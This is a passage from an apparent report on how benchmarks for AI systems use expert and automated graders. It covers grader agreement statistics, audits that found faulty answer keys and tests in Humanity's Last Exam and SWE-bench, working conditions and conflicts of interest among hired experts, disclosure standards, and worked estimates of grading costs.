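Agreement between graders is less clear-cut for fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to compare short passages by trained writers and AI models, all imitating well-known authors, without knowing who had written each one. When the researchers only prompted the models, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, and ordinary readers shifted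 in the same direction.

A test with only lay readers could therefore have missed most of the prompted models' weakness. The choice of reader mattered less for the specially trained models. This suggests that a project needs to recheck whether lay readers are good enough graders for each new system.

Experts also may not be right when they disagree with non-experts. A mistranslated dosage is wrong even if readers don't notice it. But a trailer is meant to make ordinary people want to see a film, so if they like it and editors don't, the editors may be applying a standard irrelevant to the job. Editors are still better judges of whether the dialogue is badly mixed or a cut breaks continuity.

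The film benchmarks described earlier relied on professionals, researchers or automated graders, so they give little idea of how ordinary viewers would judge the same videos. A useful experiment would have editors and lay viewers grade the same trailers, with half of each group using a rubric and half giving an overall opinion. If lay viewers with a rubric matched the editors, a project could use its editors only for writing the rubric. A match seems plausible on items like "the trailer introduces both sisters", but much less so on items about sound or pacing.

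### When an automated grader can stand in

An automated grader can reasonably replace experts if it agrees with them about as closely as they agree with each other on work that wasn't used to tune it. The automated grader in *GDPval* came fairly close, agreeing with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, measured how well each physician agreed with the others on whether AI answers met particular criteria. GPT-4.1, the automated grader, agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did in five of the seven groups of conversations. That is a good result, but the test is easier to pass when physicians agree less with each other. Where they often disagree, a grader can match the average physician and still be unreliable.

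ShotJudge, ByteDance's grading method for *Xpertbench*, gives the automated grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the experts' verdicts on GPT-5's answer as a worked example. The final score is a weighted average of the rubric items, and the experts chose the weights, from 1 to 10.

ByteDance took the share of cases in which ShotJudge agreed with the experts, subtracted the share in which it disagreed, and got 52.0%. If there were no ties, ShotJudge agreed with the experts 76% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.52 if chance agreement is 50%. Any ties would make the agreement rate lower. ByteDance also reports that ShotJudge did much better than graders without an example, but gives no figures for them, so it's unclear how much the example helped.

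A single example shows the grader either a pass or a fail on each item, never both. If GPT-5's trailer for the ferry film kept the sale secret, the grader would not learn whether a glimpse of a "sold" sign counts as revealing it. Adding a weaker answer would help, but it would require more expert grading, which already limited ByteDance to 245 of its 1,346 tasks.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about real AI answers to find out how they reached their verdicts. A small internal team turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts applied these standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then left the standards unchanged and adjusted only the automated grader until it reproduced the experts' labels.

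They first studied AI answers about the news. They measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two graders, and aimed for at least 0.67. They measured the automated grader's performance with F1, which combines how often its labels are right with how many of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Automated grader against the experts (F1) |
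|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so a higher number on the right does not mean the grader did better than the experts. The F1 figures also give more weight to common categories, and the first falls from 0.81 to 0.75 when every type of source counts equally. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' agreement on political lean fell short of the project's own target.

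They also compared their grader with two AI coding agents that had to invent their own rubrics. On whether a source was bad, their grader had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, against 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. They conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the agents didn't have the experts' definition of "bad", which included categories such as commercial content. An agent could have had a reasonable idea of a bad source and still scored poorly. Giving the agents a one-page summary of the definitions would have been fairer, and would have shown how much the rest of the expert guidance added.

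The results were also weaker for whole answers. The grader's scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores, though the agents did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. Someone choosing between AI systems would care more about agreement on whole answers than about labels for single sources.

Goldfarb and colleagues work at or with Forum AI, which developed the method. They argue that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and the same concern applies to a company that tests its own grading method. However, the experts who tested the standards for judging sources had not helped write them.

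**Judging without a checklist.** Many of the decisions people want from experts can't be reduced to labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. The benchmark uses 92 pairs in which one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

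Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models' rates were within the range that guessing could produce.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model whose preferences were unrelated to the researchers' would score between about 40% and 60% most of the time. If 19 such models were tested independently, we would expect the highest score to be about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and improved similarly when it scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence of real ability.

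The human figure is also uncertain. The ten researchers came from one fellowship and one research centre, so they may share tastes that a wider group would not. In a comment on *TASTE*, a user of the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

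Worked examples were less reliable here than ByteDance's results might suggest. Baig and colleagues showed the models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped only some models. The models often looked for simple patterns in the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. In ShotJudge, the example is an answer to the same task the grader has to score, so the grader has less need to generalise.

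Some weaknesses of automated graders show up without any human grading. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. A project can easily check for this by running its grader twice, changing the order or wording the second time. If the verdicts contradict each other, the grader isn't ready to replace people, though it could still be wrong even if they agree.

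### Graders can agree and still be wrong

Lamichhane and Yue point out that graders may agree because they have all misunderstood a guideline in the same way. If a trainer told every grader of the ferry trailers that a glimpse of the "sold" sign is too brief to count as revealing the sale, they would all pass trailers that show it. The graders would agree perfectly, but audiences would still learn the ending.

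*TASTE* shows that agreement within a group can differ from agreement with people outside it. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their differences and revise their scores. Across all levels of confidence, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so discussion didn't bring researchers closer to the other pair. The exception was the small share of judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, where the match rose from 59% to 68%.

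Requiring larger score gaps raised agreement further, from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question instead of 58. Baig and colleagues chose pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, then checked them against other people's judgments. The 77% is therefore more meaningful than agreement on items selected because people agreed on them. But it covers only clear cases, so it is little evidence of agreement on the close calls for which someone might most want an expert.

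Baig and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement. About 37% were problems that more care or information could fix, such as misreading a proposal, unclear text or not knowing earlier research. Another 44% were different expectations about how AI would behave or different views of what makes research valuable.

Calibration ought to remove the first group of disagreements. It is much less clear that it should remove the second, because persuading everyone to adopt the trainer's values would raise agreement without making the verdicts more correct. When experts have good reasons to differ, reporting the split would be more honest. Goldfarb and colleagues instead settle such cases by majority vote if a larger panel can't agree. They acknowledge that this hides meaningful ambiguity, which they hope to label in future, and that a different panel of equally qualified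 experts might have produced different answers.

The best check on agreement is an outcome that doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgement about research by experimental results instead of by agreement with experts, and its best model beat the expert baseline. The two benchmarks test different decisions, so this doesn't contradict the poor results in *TASTE*. But it does mean that a model with a low agreement score may be worse than the experts, or may sometimes be right when they are wrong.

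Film projects could collect outcomes too, for example by showing a trailer to people who haven't seen the film and asking them how they think it ends. For routine grading, it would be cheaper to mix in a few trailers with known faults. If one of these trailers shows the older sister signing the sale papers and every grader ticks "does not reveal the sale", their agreement is very weak evidence that their grades are right.

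## What later audits found: errors and interests that remained

Some of the best evidence about expert review comes from audits of benchmarks already in use. These audits mostly cover science questions and programming tasks, where mistakes are easier to prove than they would be with a trailer. In two well-known benchmarks, auditors found faults in a large share of the items they checked, even though experts had reviewed those items before release.

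### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions by experts in many subjects. Each question has a short answer, so grading is simple as long as the answer key is right.

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions and noticed mistakes in the answer key. It then had experts and AI tools check the text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted about 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers. For example, the key gives oganesson, a synthetic element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms, as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002.

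Experts had reviewed the questions before release, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to fully check its accuracy. In that time, a chemist can see that a question is clear and difficult, but can rarely look up an obscure fact.

The organisers also rewarded difficulty. Authors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and a question went to reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it. This filter removes many sound questions but very few with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions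 rises from 5% to about 21%.

In the organisers' own later check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the counting rule. FutureHouse also had some interest in finding errors, since its agents search the literature for this kind of conflict. But even 18% is a lot, because if all those answers are wrong, someone who knew every true answer would score only about 82% on those questions.

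FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Scores on it should be more reliable, though checking answers against published papers may have removed some correct ones that are too new or obscure to have much support.

### Coding tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

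OpenAI's later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. OpenAI doesn't say how long the original reviewers or the auditors spent on each problem, or how it paid them.

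The 59.4% of audited problems amounts to 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. OpenAI started from problems that o3 had failed, which made it easy to find tests that were too strict but hard to find tests that let a bad repair pass. The audit was therefore most likely to find errors that had lowered the score of OpenAI's own model.

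OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers considered 249 broken, while AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, counted 200.

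The engineers and the agents' review differed most on tests that were too lenient. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models had passed 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

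These audits suggest that the timing of expert review may matter as much as the number of reviewers. Before release, a reviewer has to imagine how a correct repair might fail a test. In the second audit, engineers formed their own opinion first and could then look at real attempts. A film project could similarly reread its rubric alongside the trailers that its editors liked but that scored badly.

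### Criteria written from one solution

Many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were faulty because a developer had written them to check one particular repair. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another, the original developer fixed three faults at once, so the tests check for all three, but the description covers only one. An AI system could do everything in the descriptions and still fail both problems.

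Memorization also helps models pass tests like these. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. A model that has memorized the repair can supply the function name the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them it recalled a setting from the software's release notes.

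The own-work rule doesn't help with such tests, just as it doesn't keep Mara's taste out of a rubric she writes.

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, found a similar fault when an AI model did the grading. Their system builds benchmarks from changes that Meta engineers had already made to the company's code. GPT-5.5 compares an AI system's version of a change with the engineers' version and scores it from 0 to 100, and each benchmark has a pass mark.

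Three engineers checked 58 of the resulting verdicts. They rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed an AI system for leaving out details, such as the priority of certain items, that appeared in the original code but not in the task description. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern. The true error rate may be higher, because only one engineer checked each task, and that engineer could see the grader's reasoning and may have been persuaded by it. The engineers worked at Meta, as did the people who wrote the paper.

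Hiding the original from the grader isn't a good solution either. When Shahidi and colleagues tried this on one benchmark, the grader passed 90% to 100% of each model's attempts, compared with 64% to 73% when it could see the original. Some of those extra passes were probably deserved, but it's unlikely that nearly every attempt was good.

In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired each of 20 financial tasks, such as writing a fund report, with a professional's deliverable. They acknowledge that if the rubric comes from that deliverable, a human win is "close to tautological". For their main results, they instead drew the rubric from other professionals' documents of the same type. They collected at least 20 documents for each occupation and used an AI model to find standards that appeared in at least 60% of them.

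Under this rubric, the human deliverables averaged 73.7 points out of 100 and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. With only 20 tasks, the margins of error overlap, so the human lead could be due to chance.

For the ferry film, the equivalent would be to collect twenty trailers for other films and list what most of them do. The rubric would no longer reward a long look across a deck just because Mara had used one. But it also wouldn't require the trailer to keep the sale secret, since the other films have no such sale. Someone would have to add that item from the brief.

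Mara would also keep a small advantage. People made all twenty trailers, so their habits would become the standard, and either Theo or an AI system could lose points for solving the problem in an unusual way. *OfficeTown*'s reviewers look for valid solutions that differ from the expected one, so they are better placed to notice this.

### Experts under pressure

Screening shows what experts can do when a project hires them, but not how they will work when deadlines tighten. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce data for AI companies, many through a firm called Mercor, for "You Could Be Next", which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. A Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), appeared in October. Much of this work is for training AI rather than testing it, but the tasks are the same: writing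 rubrics, grading answers with them and producing model answers.

Managers suspended the first project of one worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, two days after she started, and cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a worker who asked how long the tasks would last, to know whether there was time to sleep. When no answer came, colleagues exchanged tips for staying awake. Graders this rushed and tired will probably miss things, whatever their qualifications.

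Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding while pay and the time allowed for each task fell. A retail expert had to write requests that AI models couldn't handle. Her limit fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they would fail it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI.

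Data companies forbid this, and they say the monitoring software is partly meant to prevent it. But the software's time limits also make cheating more tempting. Checking credentials wouldn't have helped, because she was a retail expert. AgenticVBench's rejection of unverifiable portfolios is a sensible guard against people who invent a career, but a real editor can still hand the work to a chatbot. If that happened in a human baseline, the benchmark would be comparing one AI system with another.

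A television writer called Chris responded to the limits differently. He turned off the timer while he read instructions, and when he ran over the limit he kept working without pay. Mercor pays by the hour, but someone in his position in effect earns a fixed amount per task. His timesheets also made the work look quicker than it was. Managers who use such records to set the next limit will set it too low, and researchers who use them to estimate how long a task takes an expert will underestimate it.

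Workers usually don't know which company their work is for, and their contracts forbid them to tell anyone if they find out. Graders can't favour a client they can't identify, but they also can't report a conflict of interest with that client. If Theo's wife works for the company whose video model he is grading, only someone who knows both facts can take him off the job.

### Film workers and the question of hostility

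Film and television workers have taken many of these jobs. RightsTech's *Hollywood Workers Are Training AI Models as Job Prospects Grow Slim* (2026) reprints the opening of a June article in The Hollywood Reporter, which describes this work as growing while the traditional job market shrinks. SmarterArticles' *The Redundant Expert* (2026) lists writers, editors and development executives among the people in that article. Priyadarshini's *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (2026) describes the pay as unstable and the work as chaotic.

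Futurism reports on a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. She joked with friends that she was training AI to take her job someday.

Many of these people have few other options. According to Guardian figures quoted in *Slop Till You Drop* (Brodner, 2026), American jobs in film and sound recording fell from 450,000 in July 2022 to 326,000 in May 2026. Chris told Dzieza that this work was his only income, and that he knew award-winning producers and directors who supported their families with it.

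An Emmy-winning documentary director told one of the screenwriters Dzieza interviewed that the job felt like being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. Experts who resent the job won't necessarily mark AI work down, because they can still grade fairly, and those who need the next contract have a strong reason to grade however the client seems to want.

Clients' requirements may also push scores down. The retail expert had to produce requests that made the AI fail. If a project pays experts for such requests and lets them decide whether the AI has failed, they earn more by grading harshly, even if they like AI. A project can remove that incentive by having someone else confirm each failure.

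Researchers could test for hostility directly by showing editors the same trailers and telling a random half of the editors that a particular trailer came from an AI system. If the label lowered that trailer's score more among editors who were short of work than among those with secure jobs, the threat to their trade would be a plausible cause. The closest evidence suggests the opposite of hostility, since the *BenGER* case authors leaned slightly towards AI-assisted solutions. But that leaning could be chance, and nobody measured whether those lawyers felt threatened.

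### Who owns and pays for the benchmark

An evaluation can have impartial graders and still serve the interests of the organisation behind it. For example, a program checks the answers to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians and presented in November 2024. Epoch AI didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know.

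Epoch AI explained that its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. It also set aside some problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, for its own check.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But seeing a test can help a company in less obvious ways, for example by showing which kinds of mathematics to train its next model on. The late disclosure also meant that mathematicians who would have objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

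Other developers build a benchmark and then test their own product on it. *FilmFlow* (2026) presents an AI system that plans camera movements in virtual 3D scenes, along with a benchmark of 150 such scenes. Its developers used only outside evaluation models that shared no training data or instructions with the system's built-in critic, to avoid rewarding agreement with that critic. This makes the grading more independent, but the developers still chose the scenes and wrote the camera instructions. They also used 50 of the scenes to build a bank of worked examples and kept the other 100 for the test. A rival system without examples from similar scenes could be at a disadvantage.

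Wang and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes both Qoder, one of the three agents in FinProBench, and Qwen, one of its four AI judges. They checked for self-preference by leaving out judges from the same company as an agent, and found no material effect. Qoder finished between the other two agents, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. However, leaving out judges would not reveal any bias introduced by the people who chose the tasks.

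*FilmBench* has a similar connection that is harder to see. Its developers worked with the film studio of Hujing Digital Media & Entertainment Group, which belongs to Alibaba, the maker of the Wan video models. If FilmBench's ranking includes Wan, part of the group that makes the model helped design the test. The studio may well have joined because it knows about film, and its involvement wouldn't affect a comparison between two models from other companies. Readers need to know about the connection to tell which results it could affect.

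### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to model reports, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The table compares STREAM's requests about human grading with some of the problems above.

| A model report should describe | What this could reveal | What it could miss |
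|---|---|---|
| The graders' qualifications, affiliations, recruitment and training | Graders who work for the developer | Experts who secretly use AI |
| The grading process, including blinding and how graders settle disagreements | Graders who knew which answers came from AI | Graders who guessed correctly |
| How closely graders agreed | A vague rubric | A clear rubric that favours one solution |
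| How the developer created the criteria and checked their quality | A rubric written from the reference solution | Reviewers who had only a few minutes per item |

A developer could fill some of these gaps by giving more detail, such as the time per item. STREAM also includes questions about automated graders, including which model did the grading, whether the developer modified it, and whether anyone compared its scores with human graders' scores. Its questions about human baselines cover how the developer recruited the participants and how their test differed from the AI system's.

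STREAM covers how developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A report could be transparent even if it disclosed that the graders were tired, untrained employees. Some details of chemical and biological tests could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

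The same arrangement could work for graders' identities. A data company could show the independent body a list of its graders and their employers, and the body could confirm that none had ties to the developer. The company could do this without telling graders who the client was or publishing the graders' names.

McCaslin and colleagues also explain how outsiders can use STREAM to score a model report, using an invented report as an example. They believe many of STREAM's questions would suit other subjects. AgenticVBench, for example, would score well on how it recruited its human editors but worse on blinding and the number of graders.

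## What expert grading costs

Hiding from graders who made the work costs almost nothing. Separate graders, second opinions and later audits all take more expert time, and projects rarely publish what they pay for it. OpenAI describes the experts in *GDPval* only as "well compensated", and Cao and colleagues write that they paid market rates. The best available pay figures come from job adverts and news reports.

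### Hourly pay by field

Most published rates come from companies that recruit experts and sell their work to AI developers. These companies have a reason to advertise generous pay, since it attracts applicants. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor, one of these companies, reached a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026.

The highest advertised rates are for lawyers and doctors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports Bloomberg's findings on recruiters' ads for attorneys, physicists and software engineers. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes a Mercor listing offering psychiatry experts up to $350 an hour.

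AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that recruiting platforms advertise in each field. On December 4, 2026, the finance medians ran from $18 an hour at one platform to $180 at another. Part of the gap is because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised about four times as much as the worst-paying one for a typical kind of work.

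Pay for film work varies just as much. Mercor's *UK-Based Video Producers & Editors* is for people from leading studios, its *Post-Production Video Editor* is a more ordinary editing role, and its *AI Video Annotator* requires no film background. Pay for another recruiter's *Video Production Specialist* depends on experience and location.

Some figures come from workers and news reports rather than from the sellers. AInauten relays a Guardian report on what Hollywood writers, directors and producers earn from this work. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a writer recalls being offered $70 an hour for an "expert" role. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) quotes what people who rate Google's AI told the Guardian about their wages.

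| Work | Dollars per hour | Does the figure come from a seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | Up to 400 | Yes, recruiters' adverts, in PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry | Up to 350 | Yes, in CBS News |
| Condensed matter physics | 170 | Yes, recruiters' adverts, in PYMNTS |
| Medicine and nursing | 37 to 180 | Yes, adverts compiled by AITraining.jobs |
| Finance and accounting | 18 to 180 | Yes, adverts compiled by AITraining.jobs |
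| Law in general | 20 to 141 | Yes, adverts compiled by AITraining.jobs |
| Software | 30 to 110 | Yes, adverts compiled by AITraining.jobs |
| Film, leading UK studios | 150 to 200 | Yes, Mercor |
| Film and video editing | 60 to 100 | Yes, Mercor |
| Video production | 8 to 65 | Yes, *Video Production Specialist* |
| Hollywood writing, directing and producing | 12 to 200 | No, press report relayed by AInauten |
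| Labelling video, no film background | 15 to 20 | Yes, Mercor |
| Rating Google's AI | 16 to 21 | No, workers' accounts, in casilli.fr |

Averages are harder to use because they cover different kinds of work. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour, and CBS News later reported $105. But Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the US average for AI trainers at $31. The $31 figure includes basic labelling, so $105 is probably the better guide to professional grading, though it also covers people who train AI.

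A project usually pays more than the expert receives. According to Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, charges a fee of 33% to 43% on top of their pay. At that rate, an editor who earns $80 an hour costs the project $106 to $114 an hour.

### Pricing two benchmarks

To grade one model in *GDPval*, experts compared its work with human work nine times on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the grading took at least 1,980 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person.

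At Mercor's average of $105 an hour, this comes to about $208,000 per model, or nearly $1.5 million for the seven models that OpenAI tested. A fee like Prolific's would raise the cost per model to between $277,000 and $297,000. The total could be lower if graders ranked several models' work in one sitting, because they would read the request and reference files only once.

Grading also took longer than doing the work. An expert needs about seven hours for a typical GDPval task, so producing all 220 human deliverables would take about 1,540 hours. Experts produce the deliverables only once, but they need another 1,980 hours to grade each new model. OpenAI calls the evaluation expensive partly for this reason, and offers an automated grader that it doesn't consider a full substitute for experts.

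AgenticVBench has less to grade per video but many more videos. Its open-ended tasks produced 2,160 videos (36 tasks × 20 AI systems × 3 runs), with about 30 checks each. If an editor spends five minutes watching each video and 30 seconds on each check, each video takes 20 minutes, and grading them all once takes 720 hours. At $80 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range for editors, one grade per video costs $57,600 and three cost $172,800.

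The estimate is rough. Grading may take less time because programs run the format checks and some runs produced nothing to watch. But graders also need to know the source films, which last from four minutes to three hours. If the films average 40 minutes, watching them adds 24 hours when one editor grades all 60 videos for each task, or 1,440 hours when a different editor grades each video.

Having one editor grade all the AI videos for a task is much cheaper, and it doesn't distort the ranking of AI systems much, because a strict editor is strict with all of them. The same editor should grade the human videos too. Otherwise, differences in strictness between editors could widen or narrow the measured gap between people and AI.

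Cao and colleagues report that running the AI systems on the full benchmark cost about $7,477, including $2,905 for the open-ended family. They give no figure for paying experts. The open-ended runs cost about $1.34 per video, which would buy one minute of an editor's time at $80 an hour. Whatever the actual grading time was, judging these videos properly must have cost far more than making them.

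### The price of independence in a small pool

The rule that experts do not grade their own work is easy to follow when a project has plenty of experts, because another expert can grade the work. It becomes hard to follow in a narrow speciality. Only three of the 20 experts in AgenticVBench, for example, were independent creators of social media videos.

Suppose Mara is one of those three, and the project wants three graders from her speciality for each deliverable. She can't grade her own work, so only two graders remain for it. The project must hire someone, borrow an editor from another speciality, or accept fewer grades.

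**Hiring.** Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, so it probably includes another editor. If the three creators make 12 trailers between them, the project lacks 12 grades, which would take four hours and cost $320 in pay. But the project also has to find, interview and train the new editor, and Cao and colleagues accepted only two in five candidates.

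Experts may also want more than four hours of work. One Mercor listing for film editors was for 30 to 40 hours a week over three to four weeks, and covered both making deliverables and reviewing those of other editors. A fourth editor hired for those hours, at the advertised $60 to $80 an hour, would cost between $5,400 and $12,800.

Borrowing graders from a related speciality makes most sense for rubric items that don't depend on the speciality's own conventions. A studio editor can judge whether dialogue is intelligible just as well as Mara's colleagues, but may object to a trailer that shows its most dramatic shot in the first two seconds, which is common on social media.

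Accepting two grades per item instead of three makes the grader error in the average about 22% larger, if graders' errors are independent. That is often tolerable, but the loss of a grade can matter much more when yes-or-no answers are combined by majority. If each grader passes an item 90% of the time, at least two of three graders will pass it 97% of the time. With only two graders, both must pass it, which happens 81% of the time.

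Human trailers would then score lower than equally good AI trailers, because only human trailers have a maker in the pool who is excluded from grading them. Averaging the answers or using two graders for every trailer avoids this.

Preventing rivals from grading each other also requires a larger pool. With three graders per deliverable, the own-work rule requires at least four people in the speciality. If three of them make competing trailers for the same film and the project bars all three from grading that task, it needs at least six people.

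### How many graders each task should have

A project with a fixed budget has to choose between more graders per task and more tasks. The best number of graders, k, is

k = √[(grader variance / task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a grade)]

Variance is a measure of spread, equal to the square of the standard deviation. Grader variance is how much graders' scores for the same deliverable vary. Task variance is how much a system's true score varies across tasks. The cost of a task covers everything the project pays for once per task, such as writing and reviewing the brief and running the AI. The cost of a grade is what one person charges to score one deliverable.

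The formula follows from two facts. If n is the number of tasks, the error in a system's average score has variance

(task variance + grader variance / k) / n

and the budget allows

n = budget / (cost of a task + k × cost of a grade)

Substituting the second expression into the first and multiplying out leaves only two terms that change with k. Apart from the budget, which divides both, the terms are task variance × cost of a grade × k, which grows as the project adds graders, and grader variance × cost of a task / k, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for k gives the formula.

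Suppose a project spends 12 hours of an editor's time on each ferry-style task and half an hour on each grade. At $80 an hour, a task costs $960 and a grade costs $40. Scores run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points between graders and 20 points between tasks. Then

k = √[(100 / 400) × (960 / 40)] = √6 ≈ 2.4

so the project should use two or three graders. With $48,000 to spend, its choices look like this:

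| Graders per task | Tasks it can afford | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 46 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 44 | 3.1 points |
| 9 | 36 | 3.4 points |

One grader per task gives almost as precise an average as three, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. But measuring grader variance requires at least two grades on some deliverables, so a small pilot with two or three graders is worth paying for.

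The formula is least reliable when all graders share a bias, because averaging more grades doesn't remove it. Such graders may also agree closely, which lowers the grader variance and therefore the recommended k. Rather than hiring a third person from the same group, it would be better to spend the money on a grader from outside it, or on trailers with known faults.

Using the same few graders for every task causes a similar error. The calculation treats each task's grading errors as independent, but if the same two strict editors grade all 46 tasks, their strictness doesn't average out.

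The formula also gives the wrong answer if a project only wants to know which of two systems is better. Both systems attempt the same tasks, so a hard task lowers both scores and much of the task variance cancels. Suppose the true gap between two systems varies across tasks with a standard deviation of only 10 points. Each grader now scores two trailers, which doubles both the grader variance and the cost of a grade:

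k = √[(200 / 100) × (960 / 80)] = √24 ≈ 4.9

About five graders would now be best, assuming that a grader's errors on the two trailers are independent. If an editor grades both equally harshly, that error cancels too, and the project needs fewer graders.

Using three graders per attempt is also easier to justify when a project cannot add tasks. Once OpenAI had settled on 220 public tasks for GDPval, more money for grading could buy only more grades or more attempts by each model. Someone still designing a benchmark could spend that money on more tasks instead.

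### Comparing ways to save

The table applies several cheaper designs to the 2,160 AgenticVBench videos, using the earlier assumptions of five minutes to watch each video, 30 seconds per check and $80 an hour for editors. The shares of items and videos are invented for illustration.

| Design | Hours of human grading | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two editors grade every video | 1,440 | $115,200 |
| A second editor grades only the closest 30% | 936 | $74,880 |
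| One editor grades every video | 720 | $57,600 |
| One editor, with programs answering 5 of the 30 items | 630 | $50,400 |
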